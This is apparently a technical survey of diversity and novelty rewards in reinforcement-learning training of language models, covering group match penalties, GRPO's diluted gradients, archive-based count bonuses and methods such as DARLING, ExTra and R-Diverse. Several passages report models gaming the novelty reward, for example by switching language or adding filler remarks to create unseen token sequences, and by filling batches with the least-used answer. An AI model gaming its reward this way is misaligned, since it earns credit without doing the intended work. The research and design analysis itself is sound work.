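DivLM scores the thief above the rarer ocean because two out of eight is exactly the target share of a quarter. This scoring can make rare answers less likely. In a group with three rivers, two thieves, two oceans and one loom, the rivers and the loom each score 0.83 against a mean of 0.92, so training makes the loom less likely even though it is already below its target share. The rare answer does gain in more lopsided groups. A developer adapting the formula could fix the problem by giving the full score to every category at or below its target.

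### Where a charge for matches leads

The simplest version penalizes a response by $1/n$ for every other sample for the same prompt that matches it. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes an earlier method, GAPO, that uses almost the same penalty. GAPO also counts each response as a match for itself, but this adds the same amount to every penalty and cancels out.

Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the policy gives answer *a*. Each of the $n-1$ siblings matches *a* with probability $p(a)$, so the expected charge for *a* is

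$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,p(a)$$

The policy gives answer *a* a fraction $p(a)$ of the time, so its average charge is

$$\sum_a p(a)\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}\,p(a) = \frac{n-1}{n}\sum_a p(a)^2 = \frac{n-1}{n}\,C$$

where *C* is the collision probability. With *K* possible answers, expanding the square shows that

$$C = \frac{1}{K} + \sum_a \left(p(a) - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

The average penalty is lowest when all $K$ answers are equally likely, because the squared differences between the answers' probabilities and $1/K$ sum to zero only in that case.

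The time-metaphor policy starts with a collision probability of 0.537, and the optimum for four answers is 0.25. In groups of eight, the average charge falls from 0.47 to 0.22 as the policy moves to that optimum.

The reward for a given response changes during training. The river's expected charge is 0.61 at the start and falls to 0.35 once its probability has dropped from 0.70 to 0.40. At the optimum, every answer has an expected charge of 0.22, so the charge no longer shifts the policy on average. But the objective stays the same throughout training, which is to minimise *C*, and *C* depends only on the current policy.

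Standard training treats each charge as a fixed number when it computes an update, although the charge depends on the policy. This halves the gradient. The true derivative of *C* with respect to $p(a)$ is $2p(a)$, but if the charges are constants equal to the current probabilities, the derivative of $\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$ is $c(a) = p(a)$. For example, moving one percentage point of probability from the river to the thief lowers *C* by about 0.010, but the calculated decrease is only 0.005 when the charges are held constant. The other half is missing because every match involves two responses. When the policy produces one fewer river, each remaining river also has one fewer match, and a calculation with fixed charges leaves that out.

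Arabi and colleagues prove that the factor is exactly one half, at any group size. Every component of the update shrinks equally, so its direction is still correct, and a policy rewarded only for novelty still moves toward the even spread. But when the reward also includes quality, novelty has half the weight the developer intended.

### What the group mean takes away

That calculation leaves out the subtraction of the group mean, which weakens the push further, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show. A river in the group raises the charges of the other rivers. This makes the siblings look worse on average and the river itself look better by comparison. Answer *a* raises each sibling's expected charge by $p(a)/n$, so its net charge relative to its siblings is

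$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,p(a) - \frac{1}{n}\,p(a) = \frac{n-2}{n}\,p(a)$$

The full gradient requires $2\frac{n-1}{n}p(a)$. GRPO therefore keeps a fraction $\frac{n-2}{2(n-1)}$ of it, which is 3/7 in groups of eight, 1/3 in groups of four and zero in pairs. In a pair, both responses receive the charge if they match and neither does if they differ, so their charges are always equal and cancel.

The choice of loss changes the probabilities that training ends at. Suppose four answers have qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and each response also earns a bonus equal to the share of the other samples that differ from it. With the full gradient, the optimal probabilities are about 0.54, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.04. GRPO in groups of eight ends at 0.79 and 0.21 for the two best answers and zero for the others, and GRPO in pairs puts all the probability on the best one. Gao and colleagues tested predictions like these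 on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered with a single letter, which let them read its probabilities directly. In all 12 runs with an exact prediction, the errors across the four options added up to no more than 0.018.

When the reward penalizes matches, the remedy is to multiply the penalty's coefficient by $2(n-1)/(n-2)$, which is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. No coefficient exactly corrects a reward that multiplies quality by distance, as DARLING's does. Gao and colleagues calculated that the best coefficient recovers on average 96% of the optimal objective in groups of eight, 89% in groups of four and 11% in pairs. Their own correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it causes in the group's average reward. It needs no extra model calls when scores are built from pairwise comparisons.

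They also trained the Qwen model on open-ended prompts with the reward $q(1 + 2D)$, where *D* is the average embedding distance to the siblings. On NoveltyBench, the untrained model gave 4.33 distinct answers out of ten. GRPO in groups of eight reduced this to 3.51, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.55. A single response from the GRPO model scored higher for quality than one from the Team-GRPO model, 9.07 against 8.70.

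The drop under GRPO seems to conflict with DARLING's results, since DARLING also used groups of eight and lost no variety. The most likely explanation is that the diversity term in this study was weaker. Embedding distances in the paired runs averaged between 0.15 and 0.3, so the multiplier $1 + 2D$ stayed between about 1.3 and 1.6, whereas DARLING's multiplier can fall to zero for a response that matches all the others. The models also differed, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

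### Even over which answers?

The reward pushes the model to spread its answers evenly across whatever categories the measure can distinguish. Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of four-token sequences that appear in no other sample for the same prompt. On general prompts, the model gave 3.59 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 with the classifier. In mathematics, it learned to earn the reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was, and its first-attempt accuracy fell slightly below that of quality-only training. Both tricks create new sequences without a new solution. Any classifier that mistakes a superficial change for a new answer encourages the same behavior, because the first sample in a new class has no matches.

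Choosing which feature the diversity score measures gives more control over what varies. Fu and colleagues trained an agent for simulated household tasks, with a diversity score based on either the places it visited or the types of action it took. Rewarding varied places increased variety in places by 53% and in actions by 21%. Rewarding varied actions increased variety in actions by 58% and in places by 17%. The agent's success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.5% with the place reward and to 86.8% with the action reward.

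Another problem is that a policy can maximise average distance with only two answers. Suppose answers A and B are at distance 1 from each other, and C is at distance 0.4 from both. If the policy splits evenly between A and B, each has an average distance of 0.5 and C only 0.4, so training removes C. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* when they asked models to recommend a city to visit. In 100 samples, the model trained for quality alone kept recommending the same city, and the model trained on average distance mostly recommended two.

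Their alternative uses the determinant of the matrix of similarities between responses, which equals the squared volume that the embeddings span. Two near-copies make this volume almost zero, however far they are from the other responses. The program adds 1 to each diagonal entry to keep the logarithm of the determinant finite, then credits each response for how much it adds to that logarithm. The model trained with this version recommended the widest range of cities.

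With a perfect classifier, a penalty for matches still spreads samples evenly across categories, which may not be what people write or what the user asked for. In the invented figures for the time metaphor, human writers use the loom 5% of the time, and the penalty would raise that to 25%. The gap is larger when the prompt specifies the odds. Arabi and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to flip a coin that lands on heads with probability 0.005, and the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. An even spread would lower that only to 0.5.

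Their solution is to compare the group with a target. If $q(x)$ is the target probability of outcome *x*, and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x)$ is its share among the siblings of response *i*, the reward is

$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

With the human shares as the target, the starting policy's expected rewards are −0.60 for the river, +0.40 for the thief, +0.14 for the ocean and +0.06 for the loom. The thief gets the highest reward because it is furthest below its human share, whereas a penalty for matches would give the loom the highest reward. When all targets are equal, $q$ cancels and the reward becomes a penalty for matches.

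Arabi and colleagues measured error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, minus what a perfect sampler would score by chance. Training with their reward reduced the median error on most training distributions from 0.477 before training to 0.101. Another run rewarded diversity without any target, and its median error rose to 0.663. It combined a reward for valid output with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over possible next tokens. This result shows that encouraging randomness without a target can increase error, but it does not directly test a penalty for matching other samples.

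### Small groups, other prompts and earlier steps

A group of eight gives only a rough estimate of how common an answer is. The starting policy is four times as likely to produce the ocean as the loom, but an ocean answer is unique in its group 56% of the time and a loom answer 87% of the time. The two therefore earn the same score in most groups. The difference appears only on average over many groups, so training needs more prompts per step or larger groups to offset the noise.

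Reducing the score to a verdict of "too rare" or "too common" loses that average. Arabi and colleagues tried this with groups of 64 and targets that contained many rare outcomes. Any appearance of such an outcome among the other samples already exceeded its target share, so the verdict was the same whether the target was 0.1% or 1%. The median error ended at 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full score.

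Enlarging the group does not discourage repetition outside it. The four-name model from the earlier example already receives the lowest possible penalty for four answers, although it uses the same names on every prompt. A policy could also return to an answer it abandoned a thousand steps earlier and get full credit for novelty. To discourage repetition across prompts or over time, a developer needs a comparison set that extends beyond the group.

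### Prompts with one right answer

When only one answer is acceptable, a novelty reward can only do harm. Suppose seven of eight responses name Paris as the capital of France and one names Lyon. With a penalty of 1/8 for each matching response, each Paris response loses 0.75 and the Lyon response loses nothing. Multiplying novelty by quality does not always fix this. DARLING's diversity score is 1/7 for Paris and 1 for Lyon, so if the reward model gives Paris a quality of 1 and Lyon 0.2, the rewards are 0.14 and 0.20, and the wrong answer still gets the higher reward. The simplest protection is to set the novelty weight to zero for such prompts.

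Many mathematics problems have one correct answer but several ways to reach it, so novelty among correct solutions is still useful. *ExTra* rewards novelty only when the answer is correct. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, give a condition under which a diversity bonus is safe. Suppose correct solutions score 1, wrong ones score 0, and the bonus is a weight λ times the average distance between two solutions. If λ is less than $1/(2D_{\max})$, where $D_{\max}$ is the largest possible distance, the best policy produces every type of correct solution and no wrong ones. This assumes that solutions of different types are further apart than solutions of the same type, and that the program can identify correct answers.

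Their own method works without an answer key and treats the most common final answer as correct. Responses that agree with the majority earn between 0.5 and 1, and valid responses that disagree earn between −1 and −0.5. Novelty only determines where a response falls within its range, so a novel minority answer can never outscore a majority one. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 500 problems, removing novelty from the reward reduced the share of AIME24 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 43.2% to 27.0%. If the majority answer is wrong, the reward still favors it, and novelty can only help the model keep producing alternatives.

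## Measuring against an archive of the model's past outputs

An archive extends the comparison beyond the current group. The simplest archive is a list of everything the policy has written for a prompt, and training gives a bonus to answers that rarely appear on it. The developer has to decide which prompts share an archive, which outputs to add, when to remove them, and how to score a new response against the stored ones.

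### One archive per prompt or one for all

A separate archive for each prompt rewards new answers to that prompt, while a shared archive also rewards answers for varying with the prompt, even if they vary only in topic. The choice also affects how soon there are past responses to compare with. If training draws 100 prompts per step from a set of 10,000, each prompt comes up once every 100 steps. A per-prompt archive is then empty for the first 100 steps, and after that its newest entries are 100 steps old. A shared archive gains 800 responses per step if the model generates eight responses per prompt. If training makes only one pass through the prompts, a per-prompt archive never affects the reward.

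Per-prompt archives therefore suit training that returns often to a small set of tasks. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, train a model to propose changes to the way small language models are built and trained. They have only 40 training tasks, and a second model predicts how much each proposal would help. In the rounds from which they choose proposals for a real trial, a workable proposal with a positive predicted gain also earns

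$$\frac{0.2\,\sigma}{\sqrt{1 + N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the model has already proposed the same change for that task, and σ is the standard deviation of the predicted rewards in the group. A new change earns 0.2σ, and one with three earlier appearances earns 0.1σ. The bonus never exceeds a fifth of the spread in predicted reward, so it can settle a near tie but will seldom lift a clearly worse proposal over a better one.

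### What the archive admits

If the archive stores every output, a wrong answer becomes less novel once the policy has produced it, so the bonus steers the policy away from mistakes it has already made. If the archive stores only correct outputs, wrong answers stay novel however often they recur, so this design is safe only if wrong answers earn no bonus.

Storing a random sample saves space and roughly preserves the proportions. In the time-metaphor example, the archive holds 700 rivers, 200 thieves, 80 oceans and 20 looms. Keeping one output in ten would leave about 70, 20, 8 and 2. Chance affects the rare answers most. The sample has a 12% chance of containing no looms, in which case a loom would look like something the policy had never produced.

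The bonus also depends on whether the program adds a group to the archive before or after scoring it. If three responses in a group give the same new answer and the program scores them first, each counts as unseen and earns the full bonus of 1. If it adds them first, the answer has a count of 3 and each response earns $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. Adding first therefore lowers the bonus for answers repeated within a group, which is partly what a group comparison does.

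### How long entries stay

In an archive with no size limit, a count bonus shrinks as answers repeat. An answer that has appeared 10,000 times gets a bonus of 0.01, and eventually every answer in regular use gets almost none. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* that such a bonus therefore has no effect on the policy that training converges to.

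Removing the oldest entries first keeps the bonus from vanishing and limits the comparison to recent behavior. If the policy stops producing an answer, that answer becomes fully novel again once its last copy is removed. Decaying the counts has a similar but more gradual effect. If the program multiplies every count by 0.99 after each batch, the count of an answer the policy no longer produces halves in 69 batches, and its $1/\sqrt{N}$ bonus doubles in 138.

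Whether a model should be rewarded for returning to an old answer depends on what it is being trained to do. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) train an agent to explore web applications. An action counts as novel if it runs program code that no earlier action in the session has run. They argue that novelty must be permanent, because otherwise the agent could cycle through a few screens and keep collecting reward. That is reasonable for an explorer, which needs to find each screen only once, but a writer may have good reason to reuse a metaphor. Under permanent novelty, each of the four time metaphors would be rewarded only once in all of training.

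### Counts, neighbours and averages

Counting works when the program can detect repeats. Song and colleagues can count final answers to mathematics questions because a model gives fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many samples. Whole responses almost never repeat exactly, so the program has to group similar responses and count them together. One standard way to do this is hashing, which assigns each response to a cell so that the program can count the responses in each cell. In preliminary tests for *CDE* (2025), a method for curiosity-driven exploration, most responses landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts were of little use for telling responses apart.

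Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, replace the stored list with a second network that estimates the counts. Each time a piece of text appears, the program labels it with fresh random coin flips, each +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict the label from the text. If the text has appeared once, the network can memorise its flips. If it has appeared $n$ times with $n$ conflicting labels, the best prediction is their average, and

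$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\right)^2\right] = \frac{1}{n}$$

where $c_i$ is the flip on the $i$-th appearance. The squared size of the prediction therefore estimates $1/N$. Because the network makes similar predictions for similar texts, near-repeats also raise each other's counts.

Zhang and colleagues make this estimate at every token, add up the estimates and take the square root of the total. If all tokens are equally novel, a response four times as long gets twice the bonus. Taking the square root at each token before adding would give it four times the bonus, which would strongly encourage needlessly long responses.

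Distance scores avoid counting, but an output's average distance from the archive, unlike its distance to the nearest entry, falls slowly as the output is repeated. The loom's average distance from the example archive is 0.98, and after 60 more looms it is still 0.92. A policy can therefore keep earning reward for one unusual answer long after it has stopped being new. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) note in *BR-NS* that in spaces with many dimensions, the nearest and farthest entries tend to be almost equally far away, which makes the nearest-neighbour score less able to distinguish new outputs from familiar ones.

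### Where the count bonus comes from

The $1/\sqrt{N}$ formula comes from the problem of choosing among options with unknown payoffs, such as a row of slot machines. After $n$ plays of one machine, the typical error in its average payout is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A machine with four plays therefore has an error five times as large as a machine with 100. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, allows for this by choosing the option $a$ with the highest value of

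$$\hat{R}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log t}{n_t(a)}}$$

where $\hat{R}_t(a)$ is the option's average reward so far, $n_t(a)$ is how often the player has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of tries. The added term guards against giving up on a good option after a few unlucky attempts. As Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, the total reward that a player loses under this rule grows only as fast as the logarithm of $t$.

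Song and colleagues drop the logarithm and cap the bonus at 1. They also explain why the original reasoning carries over poorly to mathematics. A checker that marks an answer wrong will do so every time, so one attempt removes all uncertainty about that answer. Strictly applied, the reasoning justifies a bonus only for an answer's first appearance. The formula still gives a bonus of 0.5 to an answer with a count of four, even if the checker has rejected it each time. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to known wrong answers hurts performance on new problems.

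Some uncertainty remains in other settings. One loom metaphor may be clumsy and the next one good, and a policy can try a sound method on a hard problem but get the arithmetic wrong, so a single attempt is weak evidence about the quality of the whole class. Zhang and colleagues treat the novelty of a partial solution as a stand-in for how uncertain its reward is. A developer who wants variety for its own sake doesn't need this justification. In that case the bonus simply rewards rarity, and $1/\sqrt{N}$ is one reasonable curve among several.

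### ExTra: a short memory plus the current group

*ExTra*, from June 2026, uses a separate memory for each mathematics problem, which holds the embeddings of the six most recent correct responses. The program compares each new correct response with these six and with the other correct responses in its group. If $z$ is the embedding of the new response and $\Phi$ is the set it is compared with, the bonus is

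$$r = 1 - \max_{z' \in \Phi} \cos(z, z')$$

A wrong response receives no bonus. The program adds the bonus to the advantage after GRPO has standardised the rewards, so subtracting the group mean does not cancel it.

The groups also contain six responses, so if all six responses to an easy problem are correct, each visit replaces the entire memory. If only one response per visit to a hard problem is correct, the memory covers the last six visits. The memory is therefore shortest on easy problems, where GRPO tends to narrow the policy to one routine solution.

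The paper justifies the formula theoretically by assuming that the memory holds one example of every type of correct solution found so far, and that embeddings separate the types perfectly. The bonus is then 1 for a new type and 0 for an old one, so it measures the growth in the number of types found. But a memory of six entries can't hold an example of every type once more than six have been found, and a type that drops out of the memory can earn the bonus again.

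*ExTra* trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters for 250 steps and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The variant with only the novelty reward averaged 51.1% accuracy on a single attempt, compared with 47.1% for GRPO. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 70.6%, compared with 66.4% for GRPO.

These gains cannot be credited to the archive, because no run separates its effect from that of the group comparison. The ablations change only the weight of the bonus and the type of novelty score. They also include *ExTra*'s other technique, which restarts hard problems from a promising partial solution.

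| Novelty score | Weight | Correct on one attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| Embedding similarity | 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| Embedding similarity | 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |
| Four-token sequences | default | 51.0% | 68.2% |
| How surprising the policy finds the text | default | 49.4% | 67.9% |

Isolating the archive's effect would require one run that compares responses only with their siblings and another that compares them only with the archive. Without those runs, the comparison with siblings might account for the whole gain. Only correct responses can earn the bonus, so it also increases the reward for correctness, which may explain some of the improvement on single attempts. When the bonus has a weight of 5, the model does worse than with ordinary GRPO on both measures.

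### Why the least-used answer wins

A pure archive reward, with no siblings in the comparison, has an awkward property. While the archive stays fixed, the policy's average bonus is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_a}}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ and $N_a$ is its count. This expression is linear in the probabilities, whereas the average charge for matches within a group contains their squares. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so the policy earns the most by putting all its probability on the answer with the lowest count. The same is true of −log *p* and any other score that falls as the count rises.

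In the example archive, the bonuses are 0.038 for the river, 0.071 for the thief, 0.112 for the ocean and 0.224 for the loom. A greedy policy, which always gives the answer with the highest bonus, outputs "loom" every time. The table shows how such a policy behaves if the program updates the counts after every sample.

| New samples | River | Thief | Ocean | Loom | What the policy does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
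| 0 | 700 | 200 | 80 | 20 | Gives only looms |
| 60 | 700 | 200 | 80 | 80 | Alternates between loom and ocean |
| 300 | 700 | 200 | 200 | 200 | Takes turns among loom, ocean and thief |
| 1,800 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 | Takes turns among all four |

In real training, the policy writes a whole group before the counts change. A greedy policy would therefore produce several groups of eight looms, then a group of eight oceans, then more looms. The counts still end up almost even, and the collision probability of the archive falls from 0.54 to about 0.25, but the collision probability within each group is 1. The final model gives the same metaphor every time, and which metaphor it gives depends on when training stopped. Song and colleagues similarly warn that a model can maximise the bonus by filling a batch with copies of the answer that has the lowest count.

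*ExTra* avoids this outcome by also comparing each response with its siblings. Eight identical responses all match one another, so with perfect embeddings none of them receives a novelty reward.

### An even history and an uneven model

The same distinction appears in research on agents that explore an environment without a task. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) give an algorithm for visiting every state as evenly as possible. In each round, the algorithm estimates how often the policies collected so far visit each state. It then sets rewards that are highest for the states visited least, finds a policy that does well on those rewards, and adds it to the collection. To act, the agent draws one policy from the collection at random and follows it from then on.

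Hazan and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, this mixture comes within any chosen margin of the best possible evenness. Their guarantee does not apply to the last policy added, which may visit only a small part of the environment.

A single policy with the same visiting frequencies does exist. For the time metaphor, it gives each answer a quarter of the time. But an archive bonus doesn't necessarily lead training to that policy. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (2020) trains one policy directly for high entropy, much as a penalty for matches within a group does.

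Lee and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small grid world. When they left out the averaging over past policies, the agent and the density estimate that set its reward kept swinging between the left and right halves of the grid. They fix this by keeping policies from throughout training and drawing one at random for each episode. A language model developer could do the same with saved checkpoints, or fine-tune a single model on samples from all of them.

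### How small steps and a KL penalty soften the result

Language model training doesn't jump straight to the best-paid answer. In the usual setup, each answer has an underlying score that training raises or lowers, and a small step changes the score by an amount proportional to

$$\pi(a)\left(b(a) - \bar{b}\right)$$

where $b(a)$ is the answer's bonus and $\bar{b}$ is the policy's average bonus, here 0.054. The loom has by far the largest bonus, but the starting policy produces it only 2% of the time. The resulting changes are −0.0114 for the river, +0.0033 for the thief, +0.0046 for the ocean and +0.0034 for the loom. The first steps therefore take probability from the river and spread it over the other three. The policy reaches all looms only if the counts change slowly compared with the policy, which is more likely in a large archive, where eight new entries barely alter the bonuses.

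Once the policy has narrowed, GRPO can slow its recovery. If the bonus is part of the reward before GRPO subtracts the group mean, a group whose eight outputs are all looms produces no learning signal. When the loom has a probability of 99%, only about 8% of groups contain anything else. The policy could keep producing looms well after the loom has become the most common entry in the archive.

A strong enough KL penalty prevents the extreme outcome. For a fixed archive, the closed-form solution multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(b(a)/\beta)$ and rescales. At a β of 0.04, the best policy gives a loom 56% of the time and a river 19%, but at 0.01 it gives a loom more than 99.9% of the time. *ExTra* uses no KL penalty, so its protection has to come from the siblings.

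The KL penalty also pulls the policy back toward the starting policy. When all four counts reach 700, the bonuses are equal and cancel out, so the best policy is the starting one, with 70% rivers. In an unlimited archive, the bonuses then keep shrinking, and the KL penalty eventually outweighs them.

Limiting the archive to the latest 1,000 answers prevents this, because the counts can't grow forever. At a β of 0.04, a policy that stays at its KL optimum settles at about 52% rivers, 25% thieves, 15% oceans and 8% looms. The archive then has the same proportions as the policy, so the bonuses stop changing and the policy no longer rotates among answers. The collision probability is 0.36, down from 0.54 at the start.

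### Signs that an archive is failing

Rotation is easy to miss because the archive looks increasingly varied. To detect it, a developer can sample from several checkpoints, compute the collision probability within each one, and compute it again for all the samples together. If the policy is rotating, the collision probability is high within each checkpoint and much lower for the combined samples.

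The policy starts to drift toward odd outputs once it has already produced the good answers. Under the formula from Song and colleagues, an answer that has never appeared earns a bonus of 1, while comparing time to a river, with a count of 700, earns 0.04. Unless the bonus has a small weight or requires a minimum quality, comparing time to a stapler could score higher than a well-made river metaphor. The warning sign is a novelty bonus that holds steady while quality falls, but reading the responses with the highest bonuses may reveal the problem sooner.

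Several methods guard against this drift. Zhang and colleagues give no bonus for Python code in mathematics problems where the model cannot run it. Song and colleagues exclude the final answer from the policy update, so the bonus can reinforce only the reasoning that led to it. Otherwise the policy could reason as usual and attach an unusual answer at the end. Wang and colleagues report a similar problem within single responses, where directly rewarding the number of distinct token sequences led to reward hacking.

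An archive that is too small does not keep a full record of what the policy has done. A developer can check for this by setting aside some old responses and scoring them again with later versions of the archive. If responses are meant to lose their novelty permanently, their scores should fall and stay low. Salehi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a simulated four-legged robot, and old paths became novel again with archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 entries, though less so with the larger ones.

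A larger archive takes longer to search. In the same study, tripling the archive from 2,000 to 6,000 entries made each novelty computation take almost four times as long. For language models, computing the embeddings can take longer than the search. *ExTra* compares each response with at most 11 others, yet its embedding score added about 200 seconds to every training step of roughly 3,000 responses. A score based on four-token sequences added about 37 seconds.

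## Group or archive: what direct comparisons show

Song and colleagues compared group and archive rewards by training the same models on the same questions with each. A second comparison comes from studies of models that write their own exam questions, where repetition can build up over many rounds.

### Two rewards on the same questions

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on competition mathematics. One training set had 7,500 questions from the MATH collection, and a harder one had 3,840 from the DAPO collection. At each step, the policy generated eight answers per question. They ran each configuration three times and tested on separate competition problems.

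Song and colleagues first checked how ordinary GRPO affects the variety of answers during training. They counted the questions answered correctly at least once so far, then compared this with the count from sampling the untrained model equally often. GRPO led at first, but the untrained model eventually solved more questions. GRPO also tried fewer different answers to the questions it had not solved. This is surprising, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones.

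They tried three versions of their archive bonus, $\sqrt{1/N}$ for an answer that has appeared *N* times. The plain version adds the bonus to the advantage. A second version first subtracts the average bonus of the other seven responses, which can still reward an overused answer if the other seven are even more common. For example, an answer with a count of 100 has a bonus of 0.10. If the other seven all have counts of 400, their bonuses are 0.05, so the answer gains 0.05.

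The third version avoids this by subtracting a constant from the bonus, 0.5 on the harder set and 1 on the easier one. Since the bonus cannot exceed 1, the novelty term on the easier set is never positive. It is zero when an answer first appears and becomes more negative with each repeat. Both versions with a subtraction drop the novelty term when all eight answers are correct, because it would otherwise discourage correct answers that had become common.

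The alternative method penalizes an answer by 1/8 for each other answer in its group that matches it. Song and colleagues call this "batch" exploration, though their batch is the group of eight answers to one question. They also tried giving a bonus of 1 to any answer that was unique in its group, but found no meaningful improvement in training or testing.

### More questions solved, or more variety kept

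During training, models given the plain archive bonus consistently solved more questions than models trained with GRPO. Subtracting a constant from the bonus slightly reduced that gain, but models trained this way still solved more questions than those trained with the group penalty and tried more different answers on unsolved questions.

The plain bonus did not reliably help on new problems. At the best checkpoint, its first-attempt accuracy was below GRPO's in three of the four combinations of model and training set. The constant version did better. The table compares it with the group penalty at the end of training, and each cell gives the percentage of test problems solved on one attempt, then the percentage solved at least once in 32 attempts.

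| | GRPO | Archive, minus a constant | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easier set | 21.5 / 39.5 | 22.8 / 41.7 | 23.8 / 42.6 |
| Llama, harder set | 19.6 / 36.2 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 22.7 / 41.0 |
| Qwen, easier set | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 38.2 / 61.0 |
| Qwen, harder set | 39.9 / 58.0 | 41.9 / 58.9 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The archive was ahead on single attempts in three of the four rows, and the group penalty was ahead on 32 attempts in all four. Results typically varied by up to about a point between runs, so the group penalty's leads of 0.5 and 0.9 points could be chance. Its lead of 3.2 points for Qwen on the easier set is much less likely to be.

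Neither the archive method nor the group penalty prevented the loss of variety. At their best checkpoints, both methods and GRPO solved about 55% of problems in 32 attempts, averaged over the four rows. By the end of training, GRPO had lost 6.8 points, the archive method 5.6 and the group penalty 3.9. A developer who stops training early would therefore see little difference between them on this measure.

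The number of different answers in a group of eight shows where the group penalty acts.

| | Solved questions | Unsolved questions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 |
| Archive, minus a constant | 2.27 | 4.86 |
| Group penalty | 2.28 | 5.39 |

The size of the penalty probably explains the difference between the columns. Its weight was 0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. If six of eight answers are correct and match, each of those six has a correctness advantage of +0.58, and a penalty with a weight of 0.1 subtracts only 0.06. On an unsolved question, the correctness advantages are all zero, so this penalty is the only signal apart from a weak KL penalty. The extra answers it produces there are all wrong, because a question counts as unsolved only until its first correct answer, so they help only if the wider search eventually reaches a correct one.

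### How each method can fail alone

Song and colleagues give a counterexample for each method. A policy that maximizes an archive bonus can fill the whole group with copies of the least-used answer, as in the rotation among time metaphors. A policy that minimizes the group penalty can give eight different wrong answers to a question and repeat the same eight on every visit. After 100 visits, it would have written 800 responses with only eight distinct answers, without incurring a penalty. An archive would reveal this second failure, because each of the eight answers would have a bonus of 0.1 and any new answer would have a bonus of 1.

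They regard the methods as complementary because the archive brings more kinds of answers into training, which gives each group more to draw on, and the group penalty keeps the policy from narrowing too early. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from separate runs of the two methods, and no run combined them.

Question difficulty also matters. Song and colleagues trained Llama on 996 questions that it had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. Both methods beat GRPO by a wider margin here than on the other sets, both in questions solved and in different answers tried. But training on these questions did not meaningfully improve any method's test results, so solving more training questions is not enough to show that a novelty reward has worked.

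### A model that recycles its own questions

The mathematics experiments reused a fixed list of questions, each with a limited number of plausible answers. A model that writes questions has far more room to vary, and more opportunity to repeat earlier material. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, alternates between training two copies of a model. The questioner writes mathematics problems, and the solver learns to answer them. If *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that give its most common answer, the questioner's reward is the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*. The reward peaks at 0.5, when half the attempts give that answer.

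R-Zero penalizes the questioner for repetition within the current batch. It clusters questions by overlap in wording and subtracts |*C*|/*B* from each question's reward, where |*C*| is the size of the question's cluster and *B* is the number of questions in the batch. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reuses this reward and gives the penalty a weight of 1. Every question responds to the same instruction to write a challenging problem, so the whole batch serves as one large group for the penalty. The questioner has no record of earlier rounds.

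In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero's questioner went back to old questions even as its repetition penalty fell. They asked GPT-4o whether each new question duplicated any of its three closest matches from earlier rounds. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during training.

These percentages are probably too high. The judge's instructions were to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same core technique, and to lean toward "duplicate" when in doubt. The store of old questions also grew each round, so even a questioner that never changed would produce questions with closer matches over time. But *R-Diverse*, which adds an archive, was tested with the same judge and a growing store, and its duplicate rate fell from 59% to 53%. That comparison is more convincing than either percentage alone.

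### What the memory penalty charges for

*R-Diverse* stores an embedding of every earlier question that passed a difficulty filter, and never removes any. If *z* is the embedding of a new question and *e* ranges over the stored ones, the penalty is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max_e \cos(z,e) - 0.5\right]_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{mean}_e \cos(z,e) - 0.25\right]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The maximum term penalizes close copies of a single old question. The mean term penalizes a question that copies nothing in particular but belongs to a type that fills much of the memory.

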